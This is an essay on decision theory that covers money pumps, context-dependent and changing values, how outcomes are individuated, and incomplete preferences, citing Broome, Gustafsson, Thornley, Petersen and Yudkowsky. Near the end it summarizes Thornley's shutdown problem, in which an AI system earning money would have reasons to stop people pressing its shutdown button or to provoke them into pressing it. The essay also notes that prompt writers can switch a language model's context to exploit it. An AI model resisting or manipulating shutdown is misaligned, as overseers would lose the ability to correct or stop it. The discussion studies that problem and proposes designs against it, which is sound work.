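Ines's prices for tomorrow agree with the choices she makes when tomorrow comes. If an agent's values change, its earlier prices may not agree with its later choices. In June, Clara loves opera, and a ticket for a performance in December is worth €90 to her. By November she has lost interest, and the same ticket is worth €30. A trader sells her the ticket for €80 in June and buys it back for €40 in November. She welcomes both trades but ends up with no ticket and €40 less than she started with.

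The facts about the performance are the same in November as in June, but Clara now disagrees with her earlier self about what it is worth. If she had lost interest in opera because the lead singer fell ill, that would have been a change of state, and she could have allowed for it in the price in June. Mr Smith doesn't disagree with an earlier self. Baccelli notes that he could be betting in the waiting room after the operation is over but before he has heard the result.

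One way to tell the two kinds of agent apart is to ask the agent in advance what exchange rates it would use in each state, then compare its answers with the rates it uses when one of those states occurs. If they match, the state explains the change in rates. Otherwise, the agent's values have changed, or it failed to predict how it would feel.

Clara can avoid the loss if she sees the change coming, since she won't pay €80 in June for a ticket she will later sell for €40. But suppose she already has the ticket, and the trader tells her in June that he will offer her €40 for it in November unless she pays him €20 now. She knows she would accept the offer in November. In June she values the ticket at €90, so she pays the €20 to avoid selling it for €40. In December she has the ticket but €20 less, although she could have kept the ticket and the money by turning down the offer in November.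 Gustafsson's version of the pizza pump uses an advance payment in the same way. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes another pump that foresight can't stop, and compares it with bets that exploit someone whose current probabilities are inconsistent with those she expects to have later.

She could protect herself by leaving the ticket with a friend until December, if the friend charges less than €20. She could also resolve in June not to sell, but in November she would have to keep to that resolution for the sake of a taste she no longer has. If the trader could foresee her change of taste but she could not, Gustafsson's point about losing to someone who knows more also applies to her.

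So an agent with changing values is exposed to a loss when it can trade the same good before and after the change, and either doesn't expect the change or can't easily commit itself in advance. One change is enough for a loss, and if Clara's taste for opera came back every spring, the trader could sell her a ticket every year.

Some apparent losses of this kind are harmless. A man might pay an agency every June to swap his flat for a cottage, and every September to swap back. He ends each year in the same flat with less money, but he has spent the summer in the cottage. A contributor to the forum discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* argues that a money pump needs assumptions about whether an agent's preferences concern its situation at a moment or over a whole stretch of its life.

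Neither Clara's June preferences nor her November preferences contain a cycle. A cycle appears only if we combine the two, as with the company that kept changing its chief executive. To forbid such cycles, we would have to require that an agent's values never change, or at least that it always honours its old ones. The argument against the pizza cycle supports neither requirement. Clara does have a reason to resist the change while she still loves opera. If she holds the ticket and expects the trader's offer in November, in June she would pay up to €50 to keep her taste as it is.

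## Exchange rates that change with the context of choice

Clara took five months to lose interest in the opera, but Omar, who runs a small clinic, changes his exchange rates twice a day. At work he would give up five acts of kindness for one more act of honesty, because patients can come to harm if he glosses over a mistake. At home he would give up one act of honesty for two acts of kindness, because his family gets on better when he keeps some opinions to himself. Nobody counts honesty in units like these, but the numbers let us check his rates for a loop.

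Suppose he makes each trade once a day:

| | Kindness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Trade at work | −5 | +1 |
| Trade at home | +2 | −1 |
| Total | −3 | 0 |

After ten days he has 30 fewer acts of kindness and no more honesty. This looks exactly like what happened to Alice, who gave more apples for her oranges than she got back when she traded them away.

But the bottom row adds honesty at work to honesty at home, as if they were the same good. Suppose kindness matters equally to Omar wherever he shows it, but honesty matters more at work. Then he has three goods, and one list of worths fits both trades: 1 for kindness, 5 for honesty at work and 2 for honesty at home. He gave up 3 acts of kindness to be honest at the clinic instead of at dinner, which is what the change is worth on this list. The trades form a loop only if both kinds of honesty are one good, which would then have to be worth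 both 5 and 2.

The no-cycle condition requires the same rates only between the same goods, so rates can vary from one context to another if the goods differ. We still have to decide which goods count as the same. Philosophers call this the problem of individuating outcomes.

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, says that a creature that values "Tuesday-red balls" at 15 blue balls and all other red balls at 10 is not incoherent. That is right if a Tuesday-red ball is a distinct kind of ball that keeps its higher value on Wednesday. If the creature instead values every red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and at 10 on Wednesdays, a trader can give it a red ball for 14 blue balls on Tuesday and take the same ball back for 11 the next day.

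### Sen's last apple

The economist Amartya Sen thinks we can't settle such questions by looking at choices alone. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes his example of a dinner guest who takes an apple from the fruit basket if there are two, but takes nothing if there is only one, because it would be rude to take the last one. Economists usually require that someone who picks an option from a long menu also picks it from a shorter menu that still contains it. The guest breaks this rule by refusing an apple she would have taken if there had been another. Her choices are menu-dependent, meaning that how she ranks two options depends on what else is available.

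Her exchange rates may still be fixed. Suppose an apple is worth 3 points to her and being rude is worth −5. Taking one of two apples then scores 3, taking the last one scores −2, and taking nothing always scores 0. The second apple changes whether taking one is rude, but not how much she would give up to be polite.

In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura explain this with a single ranking. The invitee likes tea in a house without drugs best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine least. He learns which kind of house it is from the longer menu, so the menu works like news about the state of the world.

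Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, answers that it is, although he accepts that there are practical reasons for using consistency conditions. The researchers who looked for cycles in families' food shopping also relied on an outside judgement, because they had to assume that a jar of coffee was the same good from one month to another.

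Bossert and Suzumura try to save the usual theory by treating manners as a rule instead of a value. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu, and ask whether a single ranking explains what the agent picks from the rest. When there is only one apple, the norm forbids taking it, so a guest who leaves it may still prefer having an apple to having none. Bossert and Suzumura don't recommend arbitrary norms, but their method allows them, which is a weakness. If the norms forbade everything on each menu except what the agent took, any choices would pass the test, because a ranking that tied all the options would explain them.

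### Maurice's holidays

The more common defence of the guest is to redescribe her options, so that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome invented a traveller called Maurice to test how far we can take this. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives Maurice's reasons:

- He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him.
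- He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him.
- He would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly.

These preferences form a cycle like the one with the pizzas, but each of them makes sense. Turning down the mountains for Rome seems cultured to Maurice, so he worries about cowardice only when he compares the mountains with staying at home. The cycle disappears if we split staying at home into two outcomes. From best to worst, he then ranks staying at home without having turned down the mountains, Rome, the mountains, and staying at home after turning them down.

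Philip Pettit gives a reason to think that this is more than a trick. As Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Pettit (1991) holds in *Decision theory and folk psychology* that people want outcomes because of their properties. Suppose John wants to go to the cinema, but his mother was hoping to spend the evening with him. Going has a property he wants, seeing the film, and one he doesn't, disappointing her. To know whether two outcomes are the same for John, we have to know which properties matter to him, and Pettit thinks we have to get this from our everyday understanding of people. On this view, Maurice's two evenings at home are different bundles of properties, because one includes some cowardice.

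### Herb's shares

But we can do this for anybody. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, whose only aim is to make money. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat when I could have had Renault" and "Fiat when I could have had Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences have no cycle either. We can remove any other cycle in the same way, so the requirement to avoid cycles rules nothing out, as Gustafsson warned in the case of the pizza diner.

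An agent with ten values and constant exchange rates can choose only nine of its 45 rates freely. If honesty traded for kindness is a different good from honesty traded for loyalty, and so on for every pair, the agent instead has 90 goods, each of which appears in only one rate. No chain of trades can then go through three or more goods and return to the first, so the agent can set all 45 rates as it likes.

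In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome treats this as a problem for moderate followers of David Hume. Like other Humeans, they think that no single preference can be irrational, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. But they also think that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as cycles. Broome argues that to accuse Herb of having cyclic preferences, they have to say that he shouldn't care which other shares were on offer, which would be to criticize a single preference. If they won't do that, they have to allow every combination.

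### Scoring whole histories

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applies the same idea to everything an agent does. As AI Impacts summarizes his argument, any history of behaviour is coherent, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. For example, a robot that twitches on the floor perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 point for whatever twitch it in fact makes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for anything else. The pizza diner also maximizes her utility if she wanted to choose pineapple, then onion, then mushroom, and to be a penny poorer. Shah concludes that coherence alone can't show that an advanced AI will pursue goals in any ordinary sense.

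This kind of description is sometimes reasonable. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. He wanted to spend some time in Paris, even though the airline could claim that it had pumped him for money.

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but denies that this makes coherence empty. She argues that coherence depends on how well an agent's behaviour fits the preferences it really has. In her example, an AI assistant agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then saves $1 a week by accepting a limit to evenings only. It is now paying $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. We could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. But if the assistant really wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently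 in each comparison, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

She compares this with two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying a chat, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. Grace also thinks that an AI which starts out caring about things like money or clicks is far more likely to end up pursuing them consistently than to end up wanting an exact series of twitches. She says this is a guess about probabilities, but it is enough to answer the claim that coherence makes no difference to what we should expect.

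Her reply seems right to me only if there is something inside the agent that we can call its preferences, a condition she states herself.

 Where there isn't, as with the twitching robot, an inconsistency has nothing to conflict with.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum post, proposes a test that doesn't require looking inside a system. A utility function is informative only if it helps us predict the system more efficiently than a mechanical description would. To predict the robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over, or a much longer one that models the whole world and works out which twitch scores best, but the longer program would predict nothing extra. A chess program, however, is easier to predict by asking what would win than by working through its code by hand. Shah objects that many people predict their laptops best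 by imagining that the laptop is trying to do something, and nobody should fear a laptop for that reason. This is a good objection to using the test to measure danger. The test still separates Omar from Herb, since Omar's three numbers predict thousands of choices, while predicting Herb's choices requires a new entry for every pair of shares.

John Wentworth, who also writes on AI alignment, makes coherence rule out some behavior by restricting what the score may depend on. For example, a player in a game might have a number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it, with moves such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. Only the final number earns points. If the points equal the number, then 97 is worth 99 with one turn left, because the player can add 2. In general, a number is worth as much as the best number the player can reach from it on the next turn. This is true for any way of scoring the final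 number, so a player whose choices don't fit it isn't maximizing any such score. An agent that always swaps carrots for pizza, pizza for cookies and cookies for carrots fails in the same way, unless all three are worth the same to it.

If the game also awards points for the moves along the way, Shah's problem returns, because for any way of playing there is some set of points that fits it. Wentworth accepts this, and thinks coherence is interesting mainly for agents that plan for the distant future. But a person may want to get out of debt and also to behave honourably while doing it, and the second wish is about the moves. Omar's honesty and kindness are also about how he acts. We could add a record of his lies to the final state, but a complete enough record is just the history again. So Wentworth's restriction works for agents that care only about results, but many agents with several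 values also care about how they reach them.

### Which differences may count

Broome's solution, which Gustafsson also accepts, is to count two outcomes as different only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other. It can be rational to care whether staying home is cowardly, so Maurice may count his evenings at home as different outcomes. Herb only wants to make money, and a Fiat share earns the same whatever else he could have bought, so he may not count buying one as a different outcome when his alternatives change.

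The limit is harder to apply when an agent's feelings are involved. In a variation that Filipović discusses, Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen isn't. If it isn't, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something he minds. Either way, we need a view about what is worth caring about before we can say whether anyone is consistent. Broome would agree, since he thinks the moderate Humean cannot avoid such a view.

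James Dreier tries to avoid it in *Rational preference* (1996) by asking Maurice about choices he could never face. If Maurice prefers an evening at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to the mountains, he should also prefer that evening to the mountains. He can't choose between these two, because turning down the mountains would make staying at home cowardly. But he can imagine the choice, and if he would pick the mountains, his preferences are inconsistent after all.

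Mamou's counterexample is a traveller called Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more. She chooses home over Rome only because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. She would always rather ski than stay at home, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her choices seem just as reasonable. This shows that we have to split the right outcome, which in her case is Rome. Mamou allows that Dreier could amend the test, but an agent might then have to consider a great many impossible choices before it could call itself rational. Filipović's objection is more damaging. Herb can pass the test too, because he may well prefer "Fiat when I could have had Renault" to Volkswagen, but passing doesn't make his choices look any more sensible.

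Mamou holds that the description of a choice must already include everything that matters to the agent, and that a separate theory must determine which descriptions are legitimate. This stops Herb from inventing a distinction after someone catches him in a cycle, but he can still appeal to one he cared about from the start.

Splitting outcomes also makes the agent harder to understand. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that we normally explain people's actions by simple desires, such as wanting some coffee. The preferences in decision theory are about much more specific things, such as having coffee in the morning when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes this detailed. She would treat the detailed preferences as a summary of someone's choices, and infer the simpler desires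 from the pattern in them. In Omar's case, the pattern suggests that he cares about honesty partly because it protects patients, which explains more than a list of rates for every room he walks into.

Filipović counts two outcomes as different only if the agent could have either of them whatever else was on offer, so a change in the alternatives never makes an outcome different. Under this rule, a gift of $100 differs from a stolen $100, and honesty at work differs from honesty at home, but Maurice's two evenings are the same. Filipović accepts that Maurice then has a cycle, but says rationality doesn't always require avoiding cycles. Maurice could take the first holiday he finds acceptable and stop there.

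### Contexts that someone else can switch

Redescribing Maurice's preferences so that they have no cycle doesn't protect his money. Suppose he has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a trader a penny to swap it for a trip to Rome, then another penny to swap Rome for an evening at home. Once Maurice is at home, the trader offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third penny to go. He now has the same trip as before and three pennies less.

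Broome thinks this is unfair, "as though you stole his shirt and then sold it back to him". By Maurice's own ranking, all three payments bought an improvement. His losses came between payments, when the trader, without asking him, made an offer that turned the best outcome into the worst one. Filipović replies that the trader knew nothing that Maurice didn't, and that if the reason to have preferences without cycles is to avoid such losses, then having them ought to prevent this loss.

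Broome is right that this is no evidence of a cycle, since no set of preferences can stop other people from spoiling what an agent has. But Filipović's point means that we can't defend Maurice's redescribed ranking by saying that it keeps him safe. Foresight would keep him safe, as it did the diner in the standard pizza pump: if he expects the trader to come back, he pays one penny for Rome and stops. (In practice the danger may be small. Filipović cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who broke the axioms of rationality, which found no evidence that anyone had pumped them for money.)

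Nadia, the nurse, has less of an excuse. She requires 10 patients to give up an evening when an advertisement calls them "appointments", but only 4 when it calls them "people on the waiting list". A trader can offer her a free evening in exchange for 9 appointments, and then offer her 5 people on the waiting list to give the evening back. She accepts both offers and treats 4 fewer patients. The trader can repeat this as often as he likes, because he chooses the words. The appointments and the people on the waiting list are the same patients, and nothing about them changes with the label, so Nadia can't defend her choices by saying that they are different goods.

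So an agent whose rates depend on context is open to exploitation if it can carry the same goods from one context to another and someone else can decide which context it is in. Omar is fairly safe, because nobody else controls whether he is choosing at his clinic or in his kitchen. A language model is less safe, because whoever writes the prompt can choose its role and the wording of the question, and researchers have measured how such changes affect its choices.

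### Values that belong to contexts

According to shard theory, a view of how minds learn, we should expect an agent's values to vary with context. In this theory, learning leaves an agent with many separate decision-making habits, or shards, and each becomes more active in situations like those where it once led to reward. Omar's honesty would be strong at the clinic because it was rewarded there. Supporters add that such an agent wouldn't want to replace its values with one fixed utility function, because it would lose much of what it now cares about.

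Critics answer that the parts of a mind that work together will get more done than those that work against each other, so the cooperating parts should gradually take over. They add that people can override their habits, for instance by keeping a promise when they no longer feel like it. Supporters reply that the weights of the parts change with the context, so no fixed group of parts could take over. Neither side has shown how strong these effects are. An agent's values could also vary with context without conflicting, as long as each context covers separate matters.

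An agent sometimes has to choose between contexts, so they can't always be kept apart. Suppose Omar can spend an hour on Saturday either at the clinic, where he would perform one act of honesty, or at home, where he would perform 3 acts of kindness. If an act of honesty at work is worth 5 acts of kindness to him wherever he is when he thinks about it, he books the hour at the clinic and doesn't change the booking later.

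Suppose instead that his rates depend on where he is when he decides. At the clinic he values the honest act at 5 and books the hour. At home in the evening, he values it at only 2, which is less than 3, so he cancels. If each change costs €5, and he cares enough about the hour to pay, by Friday evening he will have spent €50 and be back where he was on Monday morning. He can't avoid this by counting the hour as two different outcomes, because it is the same hour on the same Saturday.

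So Omar's rates can depend on the context in which something will happen, but if they depend on the context in which he decides, he can lose money without anyone trying to exploit him. He can keep different rates for honesty at work and at home, but to avoid this loss he needs a way to compare an hour at work with an hour at home that he will still accept when he gets home.

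## Whether an agent needs an exchange rate for every pair of values

Omar could stop rebooking his Saturday hour without settling on an exact rate between honesty and kindness. Suppose he is sure that an honest act at work is worth between 2 and 5 acts of kindness, but has no view on where in that range it falls. The hour at the clinic would contain one honest act and the hour at home 3 kind ones, so he prefers neither. If he keeps whichever hour he booked first, he never pays the €5.

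His preferences are now incomplete, since they leave the two hours neither ranked nor exactly equal. Hosoya's theorem doesn't apply to him, because it assumes a rate between every pair of values. Behind this is the assumption of completeness, that an agent given any two options either prefers one or is indifferent. In 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, as quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) counts Savage among those who denied that rationality requires completeness.

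### Small improvements

Leah has two job offers, one as an accountant for $60,000 and one as a clown for $50,000. She has thought about both for weeks and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, any improvement to one offer would make her prefer it, just as an extra dollar would decide a choice between two envelopes that each contain three dollars. But when the accountancy firm adds $1,000, she still prefers neither job. So she wasn't indifferent between the original offers.

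This is the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Joseph Raz made well known in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz was writing about which option is better, and Leah's case is about what she prefers, but the reasoning is the same. Philosophers disagree about what it reveals:

- Raz thinks the options are incomparable, so that there is no truth about how they compare overall.
- Ruth Chang thinks they can be on a par, which is a fourth way of comparing, alongside better, worse and equal. Mozart was clearly a greater artist than some hopeless sculptor. If we improve the sculptor a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo, Chang finds it hard to believe that one small step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Yet Mozart and Michelangelo don't seem exactly equal, and neither seems greater.
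- John Broome, who invented Maurice and his holidays, thinks the comparison is vague. It may be indeterminate whether accountancy is better for Leah, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with a little hair is bald.

Chang's argument moves by small steps, like the old argument that a man with a full head of hair is bald because losing one hair never makes anyone bald. This similarity gives Broome's view some support. On his view, the ends of Omar's range should be blurred too, since nothing makes 5 acts of kindness the exact limit. A money pump depends only on what the agent is willing to choose, so all three views face the same test. Gustafsson and Thornley use the neutral term "preferential gap".

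In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator can add numbers that nobody has yet typed in. So Leah has a gap between two things only if she still wouldn't rank them after comparing them.

Choosing an option doesn't show that a person prefers it, although the usual defence of completeness is that people choose in the end. Leah will take one of the jobs whether or not she prefers it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that companies train language models on the choices of people who must pick the better of two answers and can't say that the two are incomparable. These people may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and a system that learns from their choices will treat the inconsistency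 as a mistake.

### A range of rates

We can represent a gap with a set of utility functions instead of one. Give each of Omar's bundles the score

u = r × (honest acts) + (kind acts),

and let r take every value from 2 to 5. He prefers one bundle to another if it scores higher for every r in the range. Here is what he makes of some offers of one more honest act:

| Kind acts he would give up | Change in score if r = 2 | Change in score if r = 5 | His preference |
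|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +4 | Accept |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | None |
| 4 | −2 | +1 | None |
| 6 | −4 | −1 | Refuse |

The middle rows reproduce the small-improvement argument. Giving up 3 kind acts is better than giving up 4, but that improvement doesn't settle whether to accept the trade.

These preferences can't form a cycle, because if every r ranks X above Y and Y above Z, then every r ranks X above Z. With ten values, the agent can have a set of lists, each assigning a worth to every value, and the same reasoning applies. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality doesn't require completeness and that a kind of no-cycle condition is enough. The condition forbids any loop of options in which the agent likes each at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them to the next. An agent meets it exactly when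 someone could fill in all the gaps in its preferences without creating a cycle.

Gambles make this harder, because an agent may be unsure of its probabilities as well as its exchange rates. According to *The shape of incomplete preferences*, dropping completeness from the standard axioms isn't enough to give a neat set of paired probabilities and utilities. That also requires a stronger assumption that the worth of a consequence doesn't depend on the state of the world.

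Gaps, unlike indifference, aren't transitive. Leah can have a gap between the clown job and accountancy at both $60,000 and $59,000, and still prefer accountancy at $60,000 to accountancy at $59,000.

### The money pump for completeness

She may still lose money. Suppose she holds the accountancy offer at $60,000. A recruiter lets her swap it for the clown job, and then swap the clown job for accountancy at $59,000. She has no preference between the two jobs in either swap, so her preferences allow her to make both. She would then have the same job offer for $1,000 a year less.

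Nothing makes Leah accept, though, and a recruiter who relied on her accepting might end up giving her the clown job. Gustafsson therefore uses the case as a step towards a stronger one. If Leah made both swaps, she would have done something irrational. The second swap can't be the mistake, because by then the $60,000 offer is gone and she doesn't prefer the clown job to accountancy at $59,000. So the mistake is the first swap. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent happens to do later, so the first swap is a mistake even if Leah stops there. She shouldn't give up an option if doing so could leave her with something worse and couldn't get her anything better.

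Gustafsson then turns this precaution against her. The recruiter tells her in advance that he will make four offers, one after another, and that accepting any of them ends the process:

1. accountancy at $59,000
2. accountancy at $58,000
3. the clown job at $50,000
4. the clown job at $49,000

If she refuses all four, she keeps accountancy at $60,000. Suppose none of these salaries is enough to settle which job she prefers.

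She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where she might choose either job. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the clown job at $49,000, which is worse than the $50,000 she would get in that job by accepting. At best, refusing would leave her with accountancy at $60,000, which she doesn't prefer to the clown job at $50,000. So she would accept the third offer as a precaution. This means her choice at the second offer is in effect between accountancy at $58,000 and the clown job at $50,000, and she might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her $1,000 a year and couldn't lead to anything she prefers. So she accepts it, giving up $1,000 a year even though she could have kept the same job at full pay.

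Her precautions lead her into this money pump, so it doesn't depend on luck. If Gustafsson is right, Leah has to close her gaps, and Omar has to replace his range with a single rate.

### Thornley's rule

Thornley replies that an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. Under this policy, Leah will refuse the clown job at $49,000 if she has already refused it at $50,000, and she will refuse accountancy at $58,000 if she has refused it at $59,000. When the recruiter makes his first offer, she can see that refusing it will lead either to accountancy at $60,000 or to the clown job at $50,000. The first is better than his offer and the second is no worse, so she refuses and loses nothing.

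The policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as the agent foresees the offers and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this choice wouldn't have turned down X.

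Gustafsson had considered a similar approach, on which an agent sticks to a plan unless it prefers to depart. He asks what would be irrational about departing. When the fourth offer comes, Leah can no longer take the clown job at $50,000. That job was her only reason for refusing $49,000, and having missed it is now a sunk cost.

That may be so, but Leah only needs to know that she won't take the fourth offer, even if taking it wouldn't be irrational. If two choices are both permissible, she may choose between them by any rule she likes, and once she can rely on the rule, she has nothing to guard against. Gustafsson thinks that even certainty wouldn't excuse her. If she did take the fourth offer, he argues, her earlier refusal would be to blame, and she would have had the same beliefs when she refused whether or not she slipped later. But someone who trusts a lifelong habit and then breaks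 it once has made a wrong prediction, and it is hard to see why relying on the habit was irrational.

Thornley's question also differs from Gustafsson's. He asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and an AI system can follow a policy that works even if no one could show that breaking it would be irrational.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves more general results for a related rule. The agent considers all the plans open to it, discards any that is worse than another, and never switches to one it would have discarded earlier. An agent that follows this rule never ends up with a sure loss or misses a sure gain that it could have foreseen, even when the results of its actions are uncertain. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as one reason to think that designers can build AI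 tools whose preferences are coherent for a given job but don't fit any utility function.

Critics suspect that because each job Leah turns down adds to what the rule stops her from ever accepting, she might eventually behave like someone with a complete ranking. Petersen shows that this process occurs only if the agent meets options it hadn't thought of, and that even then the number of options it can't compare with one another limits how far the process can go. The agent is like a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it might as easily have set off for the water.

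A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this only moves the problem to the beginning, since the agent completes its preferences when it picks its plan. This objection has some merit, and it also bears on Yudkowsky's objection.

### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem in a forum reply to Thornley. Whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, he said, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. He argued that this would establish completeness, and that the complete class theorem would then establish expected utility maximization. That theorem concerns policies, where a policy specifies what an agent will do after each thing it might observe. A policy is undominated if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some.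 By the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, all of them above zero.

Thornley replied that the swaps fail against an agent that follows his policy, and that the theorem assumes what Yudkowsky needs to prove. Its proof starts with a number for how well each policy does in each circumstance. An agent with gaps in its preferences has no such numbers, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Yudkowsky objected that a rock is also undominated in that sense, because it has no preferences to violate. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, can't be seen as maximizing expected utility, and still isn't dominated.

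Leah's case is a partial answer. If she faces the same choice between the two jobs many times, she will sometimes take one and sometimes the other, even after the accountancy salary rises by $1,000. No single utility function predicts this, because if it ranks the jobs equally before the rise, it must rank accountancy higher afterwards. But if we see her choose only once, there is always a complete ranking that puts her choice at the top.

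Yudkowsky's objection is stronger when Leah plans for several situations at once. Suppose a coin will decide which pair of jobs she can choose from:

| | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Her options | Accountancy at $60,000 or clown at $50,000 | Accountancy at $59,000 or clown at $50,000 |
| First plan | Clown | Accountancy at $59,000 |
| Second plan | Accountancy at $60,000 | Clown |

Both plans give her an even chance of being a clown for $50,000, but the second pays $1,000 more if she becomes an accountant. However the coin lands, she doesn't prefer the second plan's result to the first's. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that choosing the first plan is still a mistake, because she should prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better results. Thornley's policy, taken literally, would still allow the first plan, since if the coin lands tails she has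 never turned down accountancy at $60,000. If she treats her gap as a set of utility functions, as Petersen does, every function in the set ranks the second plan higher, so she rejects the first.

Leah might plan like this for thousands of situations, and she might also be able to choose between plans at random. Randomizing lets her blend any two plans, so every undominated plan ranks highest under some fixed weights on the utility functions in her set. Her plan will therefore look as if someone with a single utility function chose it. Yudkowsky is right about the plan, but it doesn't follow that Leah had that utility function before she planned. She could have picked another plan that fitted a different utility function, and her preferences didn't favour either plan.

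### Committees with vetoes

John Wentworth has defended both sides of this dispute. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza if it has pepperoni and mushroom pizza if it has mushroom. It won't trade in either direction, so nobody can drain its money through a cycle of trades, but no utility function over toppings represents its preferences. It behaves like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushroom, and everyone must agree before it acts. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, although it may need many members. He gives financial markets as a real example. Traders accept only deals that suit them, so what the market will buy depends on how wealth is divided among them, and they will never all agree to redistribute it.

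Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such committees waste opportunities and have a reason to turn themselves into something with a single utility function. Omar's range shows how. We can think of him as a committee of two, one member counting an honest act as 2 kind acts and the other counting it as 5. He can make either of two trades:

| | Gain for the member with r = 2 | Gain for the member with r = 5 |
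|---|---|---|
| Give up 3 kind acts for 1 honest act | −1 | +2 |
| Give up 1 honest act for 4 kind acts | +2 | −1 |
| Both trades | +1 | +1 |

Each member vetoes one trade, so Omar makes neither. If he had made both, he would have gained an act of kindness without losing any honest acts. Even if only one trade will come up, with equal chances of each, both members expect to gain by agreeing in advance to allow whichever one does. Once they have agreed, Omar trades like someone who thinks an honest act is worth between 3 and 4 kind ones. His range of 2 to 5 has shrunk, and offers that are closer together would shrink it further.

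The agreement is odd because both members favour taking the trade before they know which one will come up, although neither trade is one that both of them want. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that this is hard to avoid, using two plausible principles. Under negative dominance, an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Under independence, mixing the same chance of some third thing into two gambles doesn't change which one the agent prefers. An agent with enough gaps can't satisfy both principles. Omar satisfies independence, because each of his utility functions does, so he has to give up negative dominance.

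Petersen replies that Wentworth and Lorell assume an agent that looks only one step ahead and stays where it is unless it prefers to move. An agent that plans ahead can accept both of Omar's trades without a committee or a rate decided beforehand. But once it has accepted them, only rates between 3 and 4 fit what it did. How narrow a range has to become therefore depends on how many trades the agent can make in both directions. A hospital that trades nurses against beds every day will waste a lot if its range is wide, but Leah, who is choosing a career once, can leave hers wide.

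Thornley has a practical reason for wanting gaps to last. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he considers an AI system that earns money and has a shutdown button. To be useful, it has to prefer earning $2 to earning $1 over the same period. If its preferences are complete, it can be indifferent between early shutdown and at most one of these longer runs, so it will usually have some reason to stop people pressing the button or to get them to press it. Thornley proposes training it to have a gap between any two runs of different lengths, however much money either earns. The commenter's objection matters here because a system that closed the gap when it made its first plan might do so in favour of staying on.

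### Absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues suggest a different solution to the shutdown problem, in which the AI system gives shutdown instructions absolute priority over its other tasks. No amount of success at a task could then make up for disobeying. When one value has absolute priority over another, the agent compares options by the first value and uses the second only to break ties. Such preferences are called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

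An agent like this has no gaps, and no finite exchange rate either. Suppose Mira puts lives above any amount of comfort. If she only faces certain outcomes, she can still have an ordinary utility function, such as

u = lives + comfort/(1 + comfort).

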